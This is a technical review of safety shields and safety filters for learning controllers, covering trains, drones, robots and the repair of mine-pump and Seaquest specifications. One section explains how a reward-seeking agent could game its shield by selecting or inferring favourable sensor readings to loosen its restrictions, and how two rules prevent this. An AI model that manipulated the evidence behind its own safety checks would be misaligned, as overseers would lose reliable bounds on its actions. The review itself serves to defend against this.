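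The theorem also assumes that the expert has described the noise correctly. Suppose a sensor with $\sigma = 1$ always reads 0.3 m/s² too low. After 10,000 readings, the noise margin has shrunk to 0.056, but the average is still 0.3 m/s² too low, because averaging removes only errors that are independent from one reading to the next.

### Choosing evidence without seeing it

An agent that learns to spend the budget has an incentive to prefer favourable evidence, because looser restrictions usually mean more reward. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since training reinforces whichever choices lead to high rewards. Feng and colleagues compare the problem to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only the one that gives the desired result. They prevent the problem with two rules.

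The first is that the agent, including its inference policy, may not see the values of the readings it has yet to use. It sees only which readings are available and the states in which they were taken. If it could see 20 readings of the same braking rate and pick the highest, the program would still compute a bound with an error probability of 5%, as if this were the only reading. Each reading has a 5% chance of being too high by more than the bound's margin, and the bound is wrong if at least one of the 20 is, which happens with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

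The second rule is that no reading may be used in more than one control cycle, because the agent can infer something about a reading from what happens after the program uses it, even if the value is hidden. If a reading is favourable, the bound tightens, the shield may allow acceleration and the train speeds up. In the next cycle, the agent can tell from the train's speed that the reading was probably favourable.

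Suppose a program without this rule uses 20 readings one at a time, and the train speeds up after each of the 10 that are too favourable. The inference policy identifies those 10 from the train's speed and averages only them. If the noise is normally distributed, their average is too favourable by about $0.8\sigma$, but the 5% margin for 10 readings is only $0.52\sigma$. The new bound would be wrong more than 90% of the time, even though the policy never receives the readings' values.

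The program may use a reading several times within one cycle, because the agent has not yet seen any effect of it. It may also keep using old bounds. But once it has used yesterday's readings for a bound, it can't combine them with today's. The agent therefore has to choose between using a few readings now and saving them for a more precise bound later.

These rules allow narrower intervals than confidence sequences, which widen them to account for data-dependent sample sizes, but the designer has to keep the raw readings from the agent. This may be awkward if the agent needs the same sensor to steer.

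### Four case studies

The experiments compared an adaptive shield with no shield and with a fixed shield that kept the initial bounds. All agents received the inferred bounds as inputs, so they had similar knowledge, but the fixed shield did not use it. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Case study | No shield: reward | No shield: crashes in training | Fixed shield: reward | Adaptive shield: reward |
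|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied track, precise sensor | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied track, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Agents with either kind of shield never crashed, in training or in testing. After training, the unshielded aircraft still crashed 25 times in 10,000 test steps, while the other unshielded agents crashed about once or not at all. Agents with adaptive shields earned more reward than those with fixed shields in every row, and in the last three rows they earned about as much as unshielded agents.

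In the first case study, a train started 1,000 m from a station at 30 m/s and had to stop within the last 100 m. The agent trained for 80,000 steps on the same hill, with a total budget of $10^{-3}$. A hand-written inference policy combined the readings whenever 20 from within 100 m were available. The noise was uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², so the program needed a general inequality to compute the margin.

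Whether adapting helped depended on the choice of inequality. With Hoeffding's inequality, the reward was 7.0. With Chebyshev's, which uses only the variance of the noise, it was 5.4, no better than with the fixed shield. A rough calculation explains the difference. If 20 steps have passed since the last inference, the policy allows a failure probability of about $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$. For 20 readings, the margin is then about 0.4 m/s² with Hoeffding's inequality and 77 m/s² with Chebyshev's.

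The other three case studies changed the environment in every episode and granted a budget of $10^{-7}$ each time. In the varied-track study, the agent learned when to combine readings and how much budget to use on them. The table below compares its reward with the rewards from two fixed schedules.

| Setting | Every step | Every 20 steps | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope changes quickly, precise sensor | 9.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
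| Slope changes slowly, noisy sensor | 6.4 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

As the formula for the bound suggests, frequent inference worked better with the precise sensor and large batches worked better with the noisy one. The learned policy did well with both sensors. Feng and colleagues say it matched the best schedule with the precise sensor, but it did slightly worse. The policy also learned to stop running inference near the station, where the train has to brake whatever the slope is.

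In the river study, a robot has to find a bridge at night. The bridge's position along the river is unknown, and the robot can measure it only within 5 m and with its lamp on, which doubles the penalty for each step. The position is part of the safety condition because the robot may touch the river only where the bridge is. The fixed shield never had enough information to allow a crossing, and the robot's reward of −5.0 is exactly what it gets for spending all 50 steps with the lamp off. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and walk along the bank until it saw the bridge. It learned this search without being programmed to do it, because the shield blocked the crossing until the bridge had been located.

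The aircraft study uses a simplified version of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system. Another plane, the intruder, will meet the agent's plane in 40 seconds. Half of the intruders follow rules that forbid them to accelerate towards the agent's starting altitude. The shield has to treat the rest as hostile. A radio call and an analysis of the intruder's path can each signal that it is following the rules. Each method wrongly gives this signal for a hostile plane with probability $10^{-4}$ and fails to give it for a compliant one with probability 0.1.

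Relying on one positive signal would use a thousand times the episode's budget. Two independent signals have a joint error probability of $10^{-8}$, which is within the budget. The agent obtains both for 81% of compliant intruders and can then avoid those intruders with a gentler manoeuvre. This calculation assumes that the signals are independent. If one fault could cause both errors, two signals might be hardly better than one.

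### How much the zero crashes prove

With a budget of $10^{-7}$ per episode, the absence of crashes is weak evidence for the theorem. That budget allows an average of 0.0004 crashes over 4,000 episodes. Even if the real risk were a hundred times higher, a run would almost certainly have none.

Feng and colleagues also varied the budget, and the results with large budgets are more informative. In the varied-track study with a noisy sensor, a budget of 10% per episode led to 124 crashes in training, and a budget of 0.1% led to an average of 0.3. Over at least 4,000 episodes, these budgets allow averages of at least 400 and 4 crashes, respectively, so the results fit the theorem. They also show that crashes do occur in practice when the budget is too large.

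Small budgets reduced the trains' reward only slightly. With the precise sensor, it stayed between 9.1 and 9.4 for budgets from $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-9}$. In the aircraft study, however, the reward fell from 10.1 to 6.0 over the same range. The signals there are either positive or not, so the agent can't respond to a smaller budget by drawing a slightly weaker conclusion. With a budget of $10^{-9}$, even two positive signals are not enough to clear the intruder.

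### What the method demands

The main drawback is the work required before training. An expert has to write the equations of motion, choose bounds that are true from the start, find an invariant and describe the noise. The initial bounds must also guarantee a safe action, or the first shield can't be built. The train shields, for example, assume that the brakes can overcome the pull of the steepest slope.

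The case studies required 32 proofs, and KeYmaera X found 27 of them automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user can complete each of the other five in under an hour, but few engineers have that experience. By contrast, the methods that learn an automaton or an MDP need no manual proof.

Trying to prove that the invariant holds after every allowed action would expose an error in the paper's example of a train with an uncertain response, which is not one of the case studies. The example's formula predicts the train's acceleration from the upper bound on $\theta$. This is cautious when the train speeds up, but for a braking command it overstates how much the train will slow down. Suppose a train at 20 m/s is 400 m from $e$, the strongest braking command is 1, $\theta$ lies between 0.5 and 2, and there is no other disturbance. If the agent brakes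 gently with a command of −0.3 for one second, the formula predicts that the train can stop within 396 m and allows the action. If $\theta$ is really 0.5, the train needs 414 m.

Once the shield is running, the method takes little extra computation, because checking an action only means evaluating a formula. It added between 2% and 14% to the training time, mostly for inference. When the shield replaced an unsafe action, the learning algorithm still credited the result to the action the agent had proposed, contrary to the advice of Könighofer and colleagues. This doesn't affect safety, but it may affect what the agent learns.

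After the agent has used the whole budget, the program can infer nothing more from noisy readings. The agent remains safe, and on a familiar track it can still use the bounds it has already established. But if it used the budget on poor readings, the shield stays more cautious than necessary for the rest of the run. The designers can increase the budget, but this raises the accepted probability of failure by the same amount.

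## Recomputing a robot's safe set after surprises and new instructions

The train's shield could only become more permissive, so it could not adjust to worn brakes. A drone that flies into an unexpected air current needs a safe set that can also shrink. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this and reports tests of it on quadrotors, small four-rotor helicopters, as they learned to fly up and down in a room.

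### Playing against the worst disturbance

The drone's state $x$ consists of its height and vertical speed. A simple model predicts the drone's acceleration from the motor thrust. An unknown extra acceleration $d$, called the disturbance, accounts for everything the model leaves out. The shield assumes that $d$ lies within certain bounds.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a standard way to compute a safe set for such a system. It treats the disturbance as an opponent, much as the game for the water tank treated the inflow, but it gives each state a number instead of marking it as won or lost. Let $l(x)$ be the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is closer, with a negative sign if the drone has gone past it. The value of a state is the smallest distance the drone will ever reach if the controller tries to keep that distance large and the disturbance tries to make it small:

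$$V(x) = \max_u \min_d \min_{t \ge 0} l(x(t))$$

Here $u$ is the thrust over time. The safe set contains all states with $V(x) \ge 0$.

Suppose full thrust accelerates the drone upwards at 5 m/s² after gravity, and the disturbance is at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The drone's upward acceleration at full thrust is then at least 3.5 m/s². If it is falling at 2 m/s from a height of 1 m, it needs at most $2^2/(2 \times 3.5) = 0.57$ m to stop, so $V$ is 0.43 and the state is safe. If the disturbance can reach 3.5 m/s², the guaranteed acceleration drops to 1.5 m/s² and the drone may need 1.33 m to stop, so the same state is unsafe.

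Most systems have no such simple formula, so a program computes $V$ on a grid of states. It starts with $V = l$ and repeatedly looks one short time step $\Delta t$ ahead:

$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\Big(l(x),\; \max_u \min_d V\big(x + f(x,u,d)\,\Delta t\big)\Big)$$

where $f$ is the rate at which the state changes. The values fall as the program discovers dangers further ahead, and eventually they settle. For ever shorter time steps, this rule becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name.

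The learning controller may apply any command while $V$ is above 0. At the edge of the safe set, a safety controller takes over and applies the command that raises $V$ fastest under the worst disturbance.

### Estimating the disturbance in flight

Fisac and colleagues estimate the bounds on $d$ from flight data. The program subtracts the predicted acceleration from the measured one, which gives a noisy measurement of $d$ at the drone's current height and speed.

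A Gaussian process extends these measurements to states the drone has not visited. It assumes that $d$ is similar in similar states. For every state, it gives a mean $\bar{d}(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near the measurements and larger elsewhere. The new bounds are the 95% interval, $\bar{d}(x) \pm 1.96\,\sigma(x)$, and the program recomputes $V$ from them. The program also has to learn from the data how far the similarity extends, so an estimate from a short flight can be badly wrong.

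The 95% applies to each state separately, so the recomputed safe set as a whole has no 95% guarantee. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) addresses this more directly. One version of its method sets the width of its bounds so that they are correct on the solver's grid with a chosen probability. The method needs no initial model of the motion.

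### Between the surprise and the new safe set

Recomputing $V$ can take seconds or minutes, and the drone keeps flying in the meantime. Fisac and colleagues prove that the old $V$ can still be used to protect the drone if the model is wrong only in some states. Suppose that for some $\alpha \ge 0$, the true disturbance lies within the bounds in every state where $V(x) = \alpha$. If the drone starts in the set of states where $V(x) \ge \alpha$, the safety controller can then keep it there forever.

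This works because the drone's state changes continuously. To get from a value of 0.43 to a crash, the drone has to pass through 0.2. If the bounds are right everywhere on the 0.2 contour, the safety controller can stop the drone there, even if the model is completely wrong closer to the floor.

After each measurement, the program could calculate the probability that such a contour exists between 0 and the drone's current value. The safety controller would take over once this probability fell to a threshold $\gamma_0$. If the safety controller then stayed in control, the drone would remain safe forever with probability at least $\gamma_0$, assuming the Gaussian process describes the disturbance well. If the learner resumed control instead, a later takeover would bring a new risk.

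This calculation is too slow for a small drone, and existing numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once. The experiments instead checked only the probability $\lambda(x)$ that the disturbance lies within the bounds in the current state. Suppose the bounds are ±0.98 m/s², computed from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If new measurements move the mean to 0.6 m/s² and leave the standard deviation unchanged, $\lambda$ falls from 95% to 78%. If the designers have set the threshold at 80%, the safety controller takes over until $\lambda$ recovers.

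The resulting guarantee is weaker. With probability at least $\lambda(x)$, the safety controller will keep $V$ from falling at that moment, but this guarantees nothing about the states the drone reaches next. The controller also still relies on the old $V$, and therefore on the model that is now in doubt. Near the floor it commands full thrust, which is sensible under almost any disturbance, but in a more complicated system the action that is safest under the old model could be a bad one.

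### Three quadrotor experiments

In all three experiments, a policy-gradient algorithm adjusted the weights of the drone's controller during the flight so that the drone would follow a target height more closely.

The first experiment used a fixed bound of ±1.5 m/s² and no checks or updates. The drone started in mid-air with the learner's weights all at zero, so it fell. The safety controller stopped the fall just above the floor and kept intervening while the learner made little progress, partly because these interventions hid the effects of the learner's commands. After about 40 seconds the drone climbed, and after 60 it roughly followed its target height, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

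The second experiment added the updates and the local check. After 10 seconds of flight, the program estimated new bounds and spent about 2 seconds computing a new safe set. This set was too large because the program had estimated the bounds from too little data. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new bounds, and the safety controller repeatedly kept it from descending. An update based on 20 seconds of data then produced a smaller set, though still larger than the initial one, and the check caused no further interventions. The drone had never left this final safe set, even before the program computed it, so the check made up for the bad update in this flight.

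In the third experiment, Fisac and colleagues switched off the updates and placed a fan on the floor, angled slightly upwards, so that its effect was strongest at low heights. They turned the fan on after about 45 seconds. The drone hit the floor several times without the local check, but with it, the drone detected the discrepancy and stayed above the affected region for the rest of the flight.

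The fan test shows that a robot can react to a surprise before it has a new safe set. But the test compared only individual flights, and the fan was a favourable case because its effect grew gradually as the drone descended. The drone could therefore detect the change while it still had room to climb. It would not have had that warning with a sudden downdraught just above the floor.

### Why a shrinking set is harder to update

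Two seconds was enough to recompute the safe set when the state had two numbers. With 50 grid points per number, that grid has 2,500 points, but the grid for a more detailed quadrotor model with ten numbers would have about $10^{17}$.

Warm-starting, which begins the computation from the old $V$ instead of from $l$, can save time. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) prove in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* that the result is always safe once the computation has converged. Before then, its safety depends on which way the world has changed.

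If the hazards or disturbances have become smaller, the old values are too low. The computation raises them without ever exceeding the true values, so the program can install an unfinished result at any time, though the final result may remain somewhat too cautious. If the hazards or disturbances have grown, the old values are too high, and the computation lowers them to the true values. Unfinished results may still include states that are no longer safe, so the program has to wait for the computation to finish, and the old safe set is dangerous to use in the meantime.

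The effect of warm-starting on computation time also varied. In a two-dimensional example, it cut the time from 21.4 to 7.7 seconds when disturbances became larger, but raised it from 6.0 to 11.7 seconds when they became smaller. For a ten-dimensional quadrotor that became heavier and met stronger winds, the computation still took 2.8 hours with warm-starting, compared with 3.7 hours without it.

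*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) made such updates much faster. It split the ten-dimensional model into three parts, two with four dimensions and one with two, and computed a rough solution on a coarse grid before refining it. With the split, an update took about 3.1 hours. Adding the coarse grid and warm-starting reduced this to 2 minutes.

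Because a drone can travel a long way in the 2 minutes the computation takes, the framework confines it during that time to a smaller part of the old safe set, bounded by a contour on which the disturbance bounds still hold. This tends to be very restrictive, and it protects the drone only if such a contour exists and the drone is on the safe side of it.

### Keeping a greater distance after an error

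When the robot's model fails, the method in *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) keeps the robot further away from known hazards until the model works again, which takes much less computation. The paper tests the method on a 10-by-10 grid with 16 holes. A small neural network predicts where each action will take the robot, and an ordinary shield blocks actions predicted to end in a hole.

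After each step, the program measures its prediction error, which is the distance between the predicted position and the real one. It uses the largest recent error as an extra safety margin and blocks every action whose predicted destination is within that margin of a hole. Meanwhile, it collects 1,000 steps of data and retrains the network. It removes the margin once the predictions have been correct for 800 steps.

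In the experiment, the ice became slippery after 350 episodes, and each action then moved the robot two squares instead of one. The prediction was wrong by one square, so the method added a margin of one square around each hole, which is exactly what the change required. An error that varied from place to place would be harder to cover with a margin based on past errors.

The robot learned throughout by Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. Averaged over 50 trials, the probability of reaching an unsafe state was 0.772% without a shield, 0.0156% with a shield alone and 0.00179% with the extra margin. The margin therefore reduced the probability by a factor of 8.7 compared with the shield alone, which Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues describe as one order of magnitude. In 60% of trials, the robot with the extra margin never fell into a hole.

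The method has no formal guarantee, and it doesn't protect the robot on the first slide because it adds the margin only after a wrong prediction. The robot also took longer to find a new route on the slippery ice. In 2 of the 50 trials, it never recovered after the ice returned to normal. It kept going into holes because its model was inaccurate, so it collected no useful data for correcting the model.

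### Hazards described in words

A robot's safe set can be wrong even when its measurements match its model, because someone may want it to avoid something the designers never listed. For example, a robot that maps only solid obstacles treats a rug as open floor. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) let a person add such hazards by speaking to the robot.

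If the person says "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", a vision-language model, which relates text to images, draws a box around that area in the camera image. The program uses the camera's depth readings to project the box onto the floor and adds the resulting region to the hazards. It then updates $V$, starting from the previous solution because a new hazard usually affects only part of the map.

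Robots that explore unknown buildings can avoid shrinking their safe set by treating unseen areas as occupied, so that new observations open up space. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) uses this approach. The approach doesn't help with the rug, which the robot has already seen and classified as free floor. Each new instruction of this kind can only shrink the safe set, so the unfinished results of a warm start overestimate it.

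Santos and colleagues tested the method in two simulated homes and on a small wheeled robot. The robot followed a conventional path planner, so no policy was being trained. In all three main tests, only the robot with the updated safety filter avoided both the solid obstacles and the hazards named by the person. Telling only the planner about the new hazard was not enough. In the simulated home gym, for example, the robot whose planner alone was updated failed to find a way around the exercise area and collided. The filter added travel time. The real robot took 26 seconds to go around the taped-off area, compared with 18 for one that drove through it.

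These tests show what the method can do in a few scenes, but they don't measure how often it fails. The filter protects only the region that the vision-language model marks. For "floormat and weights", that region was 17% smaller than the real one, and for "exercise station" it was four times as large. Santos and colleagues leave guarantees for the marking step to future work.

### Making the hazard an input

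Even with a warm start, recomputing the safe set after each instruction takes time. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training one filter beforehand for many possible hazards. The user then gives the filter an image of what must not happen, such as sweets lying in a certain part of a table.

The filter relies on a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into lists of numbers and predicts how actions will change them. A second network learns to measure how similar two situations are in ways that matter for safety. During training, the program picks random images from its dataset and treats each as the hazard. It learns a value function $V(z; z_c)$, where $z$ represents the current situation and $z_c$ the hazard. As in the quadrotor method, the value describes the closest the robot would come to the hazard if it took the best available actions.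 To change the hazard, the program only needs to replace $z_c$.

The user can also change how much distance the robot keeps from a hazard without retraining the filter. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising the similarity threshold by a fixed amount shifts the whole value function by that amount, because the computation consists of minima, maxima and averages. They choose the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$, a new example of the hazard is recognised with probability at least $1-\alpha$, provided it resembles the labelled ones. With the robot arm they used $\alpha = 0.1$, which allows up to a 10% chance of missing a new example.

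This guarantee covers only the recognition of a hazard that is already present, not the learned value function's prediction of whether the robot can still avoid it. In a simulated driving task, the researchers started a car from 250 states that were known to be safe. The car stayed safe in 92.4% of runs with the adaptable filter and in 90.8% with a filter trained for one fixed hazard. The difference is only four runs, so adapting did not measurably reduce safety, but the filters failed in 19 and 23 runs, respectively, that a perfect filter would have kept safe. A version that was given the car's exact position kept it safe in 98.8% of runs.

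When a real robot arm swept objects across a table, the filter kept them at the required distance from the forbidden region more than 98% of the time. The researchers had also trained separate fixed filters for particular forbidden regions. When the forbidden region lay between two of these, the adaptable filter recognised it, but none of the fixed ones did. A person controlled the arm, so again no policy was learning. The method can adapt only to hazards that resemble images from its training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) applies the same approach to instructions given in words.

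### If the robot is already too close

Santos and colleagues varied when the person gave the instruction. In the simulated gym, the robot avoided the exercise area if it heard the command after 6 or 9 seconds, but after 12 seconds it was too close to do so. Updating the safe set took about 3 seconds, during which the robot could travel about 3 m at its top speed of 1 m/s. The simulated robot could not stop and wait, because its lowest speed was 0.1 m/s. The real robot was able to stop and could in principle have paused until the new safe set was ready, but the method did not include this.

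Once the robot is in a state that the new hazard has made unsafe, the filter can only choose the action that gets it out fastest. AnySafe removes the recomputation delay, but its fallback is also only the best available attempt to stay away. Faster updates reduce the number of states in which an instruction comes too late, but a robot that cannot stop instantly will always have some.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter that is guaranteed to bring a system back towards its safe set after it has crossed the boundary, if the set meets a condition on how well it withstands disturbances. This is useful for a robot that has driven onto a rug, since leaving the rug limits the damage, but not for a drone that would hit the floor before it could return.

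## Rewriting the specification when its assumptions fail

Sometimes the rules become impossible to keep, as in the mine pump problem when high water and methane coincide. A better model or a faster computation cannot help then, so Georgescu and colleagues change the specification itself. Their program detects that an assumption has failed and rewrites it. If the system can then no longer keep all its rules, the program also weakens some of them. It then computes a new shield from the revised specification.

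### Assumptions and guarantees

The specifications are in a fragment of temporal logic called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. They all have the form

$$\Big(\theta^e \wedge G\rho^e \wedge \bigwedge_i GF\,J_i^e\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta^s \wedge G\rho^s \wedge \bigwedge_j GF\,J_j^s\Big)$$

The left half states the assumptions about the environment ($e$), and the right half states what the system ($s$) must guarantee if those assumptions hold. In each half, $\theta$ describes the initial state, $\rho$ restricts what may happen from one step to the next, and each $J$ is a condition that must hold infinitely often. $GF$ expresses this last requirement by saying that, at every step, the condition will hold then or later.

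Restricting the specification to GR(1) makes it practical to compute a controller, because the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game. For arbitrary linear temporal logic formulas, it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

For GR(1), the winning region also depends on the guarantees about what must happen infinitely often. The shield therefore keeps the agent's goals achievable, but the agent could put off a goal forever without the shield intervening.

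Once an assumption fails, the formula gives such a shield no basis for blocking any action, because it is an implication, which is true whenever its left side is false.

### A conflict in the mine

The mine has a sensor for high water, a sensor for methane and a pump. Running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. The specification consists of two guarantees and two assumptions:

- Guarantee 1: $G(\text{highwater} \rightarrow X\,\text{pump})$. If the water is high, the pump runs at the next step.
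- Guarantee 2: $G(\text{methane} \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump})$. If there is methane, the pump is off at the next step.
- Assumption 1: $G((Y\,\text{pump} \wedge \text{pump}) \rightarrow X\,\neg\text{highwater})$. After two steps of pumping, the water is no longer high. ($Y$ means "at the previous step".)
- Assumption 2: $G(\neg\text{highwater} \vee \neg\text{methane})$. High water and methane never occur together.

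While the assumptions hold, the shield only has to turn the pump on after a high-water alarm and off after a methane alarm. If neither alarm has sounded, it leaves the choice to the agent, which can then pump early while electricity is cheap.

If both sensors raise an alarm at once, guarantee 1 requires the pump to run at the next step and guarantee 2 forbids it. Either action breaks a guarantee, and the original specification gives no reason to prefer one action to the other.

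### From the violation to a new shield

Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues (2023) developed the repair procedure in *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers* for controllers that choose every action themselves. They report that it found a realizable specification in almost all of their benchmark cases. Georgescu and colleagues combine it with a shield and a learning agent.

1. A monitor compares each step with the assumptions. When it observes high water and methane together, it reports that assumption 2 has failed.
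2. The program pauses the agent.
3. A learner looks for weaker assumptions that allow the observed run. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules consistent with given examples. Here, the simplest solution is to delete assumption 2.
4. A synthesis program tests whether the guarantees are still realizable. They are not, because the environment can now raise both alarms at once. The synthesis program returns this plan, called a counter-strategy.
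5. The learner uses the counter-strategy as a new example and looks for weaker guarantees that the plan doesn't break. It changes guarantee 1 to $G((\text{highwater} \wedge \neg\text{methane}) \rightarrow X\,\text{pump})$, so the pump has to run only if there is no methane. If the specification were still unrealizable, the program would repeat this step with another counter-strategy.
6. The program computes a new winning region and a new shield, and the agent continues.

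The learner could instead have weakened guarantee 2, so that the pump must stay off in methane only if the water is not high. That specification is also realizable. Georgescu and colleagues weaken guarantee 1 because they assume that running the pump in methane is highly dangerous, a judgement about mines that is not expressed in the formulas.

The pause in step 2 causes no problems in a simulation, which can wait for the repair to finish. In a real mine, the water would keep rising during the repair, and the pump would have to be either on or off.

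### What the theorem guarantees

Georgescu and colleagues prove four properties of the repaired specification, provided that the original one was realizable.

- **The new assumptions allow the observed run.** The behaviour that caused the alarm no longer counts as a violation. The environment can still do something else that the new assumptions exclude, which would require another repair.
- **The new specification is realizable.** Some strategy keeps all the new guarantees whatever the environment does within the new assumptions.
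- **The new assumptions are no stronger than the old ones.** Every infinite run that satisfied the old assumptions also satisfies the new ones, so the new shield also covers the environments for which the old one was built.
- **The new guarantees are no stronger than the old ones.** Every run that satisfied the old guarantees satisfies the new ones, but the reverse need not be true.

Georgescu and colleagues describe the result as a formal guarantee that safety and liveness persist across repairs, though the guarantee covers the repaired specification rather than the original. In the mine, the system still guarantees that the pump never runs when methane is present, but no longer that it runs whenever the water is high.

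The theorem does not limit how much a repair may give up. Deleting every assumption and guarantee would satisfy all four properties, as Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*. The search therefore has to guard against such a repair, which it does by trying smaller changes before larger ones.

### Whether the current state is still safe

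A corollary to the theorem states that the new winning region contains the state the agent is in when the violation occurs, so the agent always has an allowed action after the repair. Georgescu and colleagues derive the corollary from two of the four properties: the new assumptions allow the observed run, and the new guarantees are no stronger than the old ones.

These properties do not imply the corollary. They show that nothing so far has broken the new rules, but the winning region depends on what the environment can do next. Weaker assumptions give the environment more options, so the winning region can shrink if the guarantees stay the same. Weaker guarantees can enlarge it again, but not necessarily by enough to include the current state.

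Realizability guarantees a strategy that satisfies the specification only from the initial states that the specification describes. In the *Seaquest* specification, the submarine starts at the surface. A strategy that begins there can avoid deep water, so its existence doesn't guarantee that a submarine already in deep water can stay safe.

In the paper's appendix, Georgescu and colleagues sketch a proof that the repaired shield cannot allow the current run to violate the repaired specification. They argue that such a violation would contradict the fact that the shield implements a winning strategy. This argument works for runs that the new shield has controlled from the start. However, the current run began under the old shield, and they never show that the new strategy can take over from the state that run has reached.

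The corollary still holds in the mine. Under the repaired rules, the pump has at least one allowed setting for every combination of sensor readings, so the agent cannot be in a losing state.

It is also true for the oxygen rule in *Seaquest*, but only because of the game's particular numbers. The submarine can hold 64 units of oxygen, dive to a depth of 92 and rise 4 levels per step. It uses 1 unit per step until it has 48 left, and 2 units per step after that. Surfacing from the greatest depth takes 23 steps and uses 46 units at the faster rate, so a submarine that starts rising with 48 units reaches the surface with 2 left.

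Suppose the faster rate began at 40 units instead. The old shield would let the submarine be at depth 92 with 40 units, because surfacing would take only 23 at the slower rate. The submarine could easily get there, since diving straight down leaves it with at least 41 units. At 2 units per step, however, its oxygen would run out after 20 steps, at depth 12. A repaired specification could still have all four properties in the theorem, because a submarine starting at the surface could avoid this situation, but the corollary would be false.

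The corollary also requires that the repaired specification be realizable from the current state. The program could check this by looking for the state in the new winning region. It could also make the current state the initial condition before testing realizability, as Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) do in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*. If that test succeeds, the robot can continue from where it is.

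If the test fails, the repair procedure should not keep weakening guarantees until the test passes. For the submarine at depth 92, a procedure that did this would eventually delete the oxygen rule, and the test would pass even though the crew could not be saved.

### The mine pump experiment

To test the method on a learning agent, Georgescu and colleagues built a simulated mine in which water inflow, methane and electricity prices change at random. Water above level 10 counts as high, and the level cannot rise above 18. The agent loses reward for switching the pump, using electricity and letting the water get high, so all rewards are negative.

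High water and methane never coincided during training, but they could in the test environment. The agents used Q-learning with a neural network and trained for 200,000 steps. The table shows averages over 10 runs for the learning agents. Success is the share of episodes without any violation.

| Controller or agent | Training reward | Training success | Test reward | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
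| Fixed controller, original rules | −850 | 1.00 | −821 | 0.00 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −828 | 1.00 | −1,018 | 1.00 |
| Agent without a shield | −883 | 0.00 | −672 | 0.00 |
| Agent with a static shield | −807 | 1.00 | −747 | 0.00 |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | −807 | 1.00 | −765 | 1.00 |

The static shield enforced both original guarantees where it could and allowed any action when they conflicted. It failed in every test episode, although the agent spent 99% of its time in the winning region. An episode counts as a failure after one bad step, so the difference between 0.00 and 1.00 comes from about 1% of the steps. Those steps still matter in a mine, because the agent with the static shield ran the pump in methane at least once in every test episode.

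Repairing the shield had little effect on reward. The adaptive shield's average was 18 points below the static shield's, a difference that chance could explain. The fixed controller with the repaired rules was just as safe but earned much less reward, because it pumps only when the water is high and so cannot take advantage of cheap electricity.

Georgescu and colleagues also tested two algorithms that treat safety as a constraint during training and do not block actions afterwards. Both obeyed the rules in the training mine, where the dangerous combination never occurred, but they succeeded in only 1% of episodes in the test environment.

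The researchers measured success against the repaired guarantees. This is a reasonable test of whether the shield enforces its new rules, since no controller could have met the original guarantees once the alarms coincided, but it does not show whether the mine floods. In the simulation, methane lasts four steps on average once it appears. At the highest inflow, 2 units per step, that is long enough for the water to rise from the alarm level to the maximum while the repaired rules keep the pump off.

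Another version of the specification addresses this by requiring that high water always eventually clears. That requirement is unrealizable if methane can stay forever, so Georgescu and colleagues added the assumption $GF(\neg\text{methane} \wedge X\,\neg\text{methane})$. Under this assumption, there will always be another period of at least two steps without methane, which gives the pump time to clear the water.

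The realizability test helps here by revealing an assumption that an engineer might have left unstated. But the monitor can never establish that this assumption has failed, because the air could still clear after any number of steps with methane. It can only warn that no methane-free period has occurred for a long time. The warning does not trigger a repair, so the method cannot recover automatically when a liveness assumption fails.

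### The Seaquest experiment

In *Seaquest*, the agents learned from screen images for 10 million steps and encountered the faster oxygen use only in the test environment. The results are averages over five runs, with standard errors for the test rewards.

| Agent | Training reward | Training success | Test reward | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 142 | 0.19 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Static shield, original rules | 224 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
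| Shield repaired in advance | 262 | 1.00 | 75.6 ± 13.9 | 1.00 |
| Adaptive shield | 225 | 1.00 | 58.8 ± 20.4 | 1.00 |

The adaptive shield prevented every oxygen failure and kept the submarine in the winning region throughout the tests, while the static shield kept it there 71% of the time. This agrees with the calculation that the corollary holds when the faster rate begins at 48 units.

Agents using the shield repaired in advance earned a higher average reward. They had trained with the stricter rules, while agents using the adaptive shield encountered those rules only during testing. But with only five runs, the difference in reward is smaller than its uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether repairing the shield later reduces reward.

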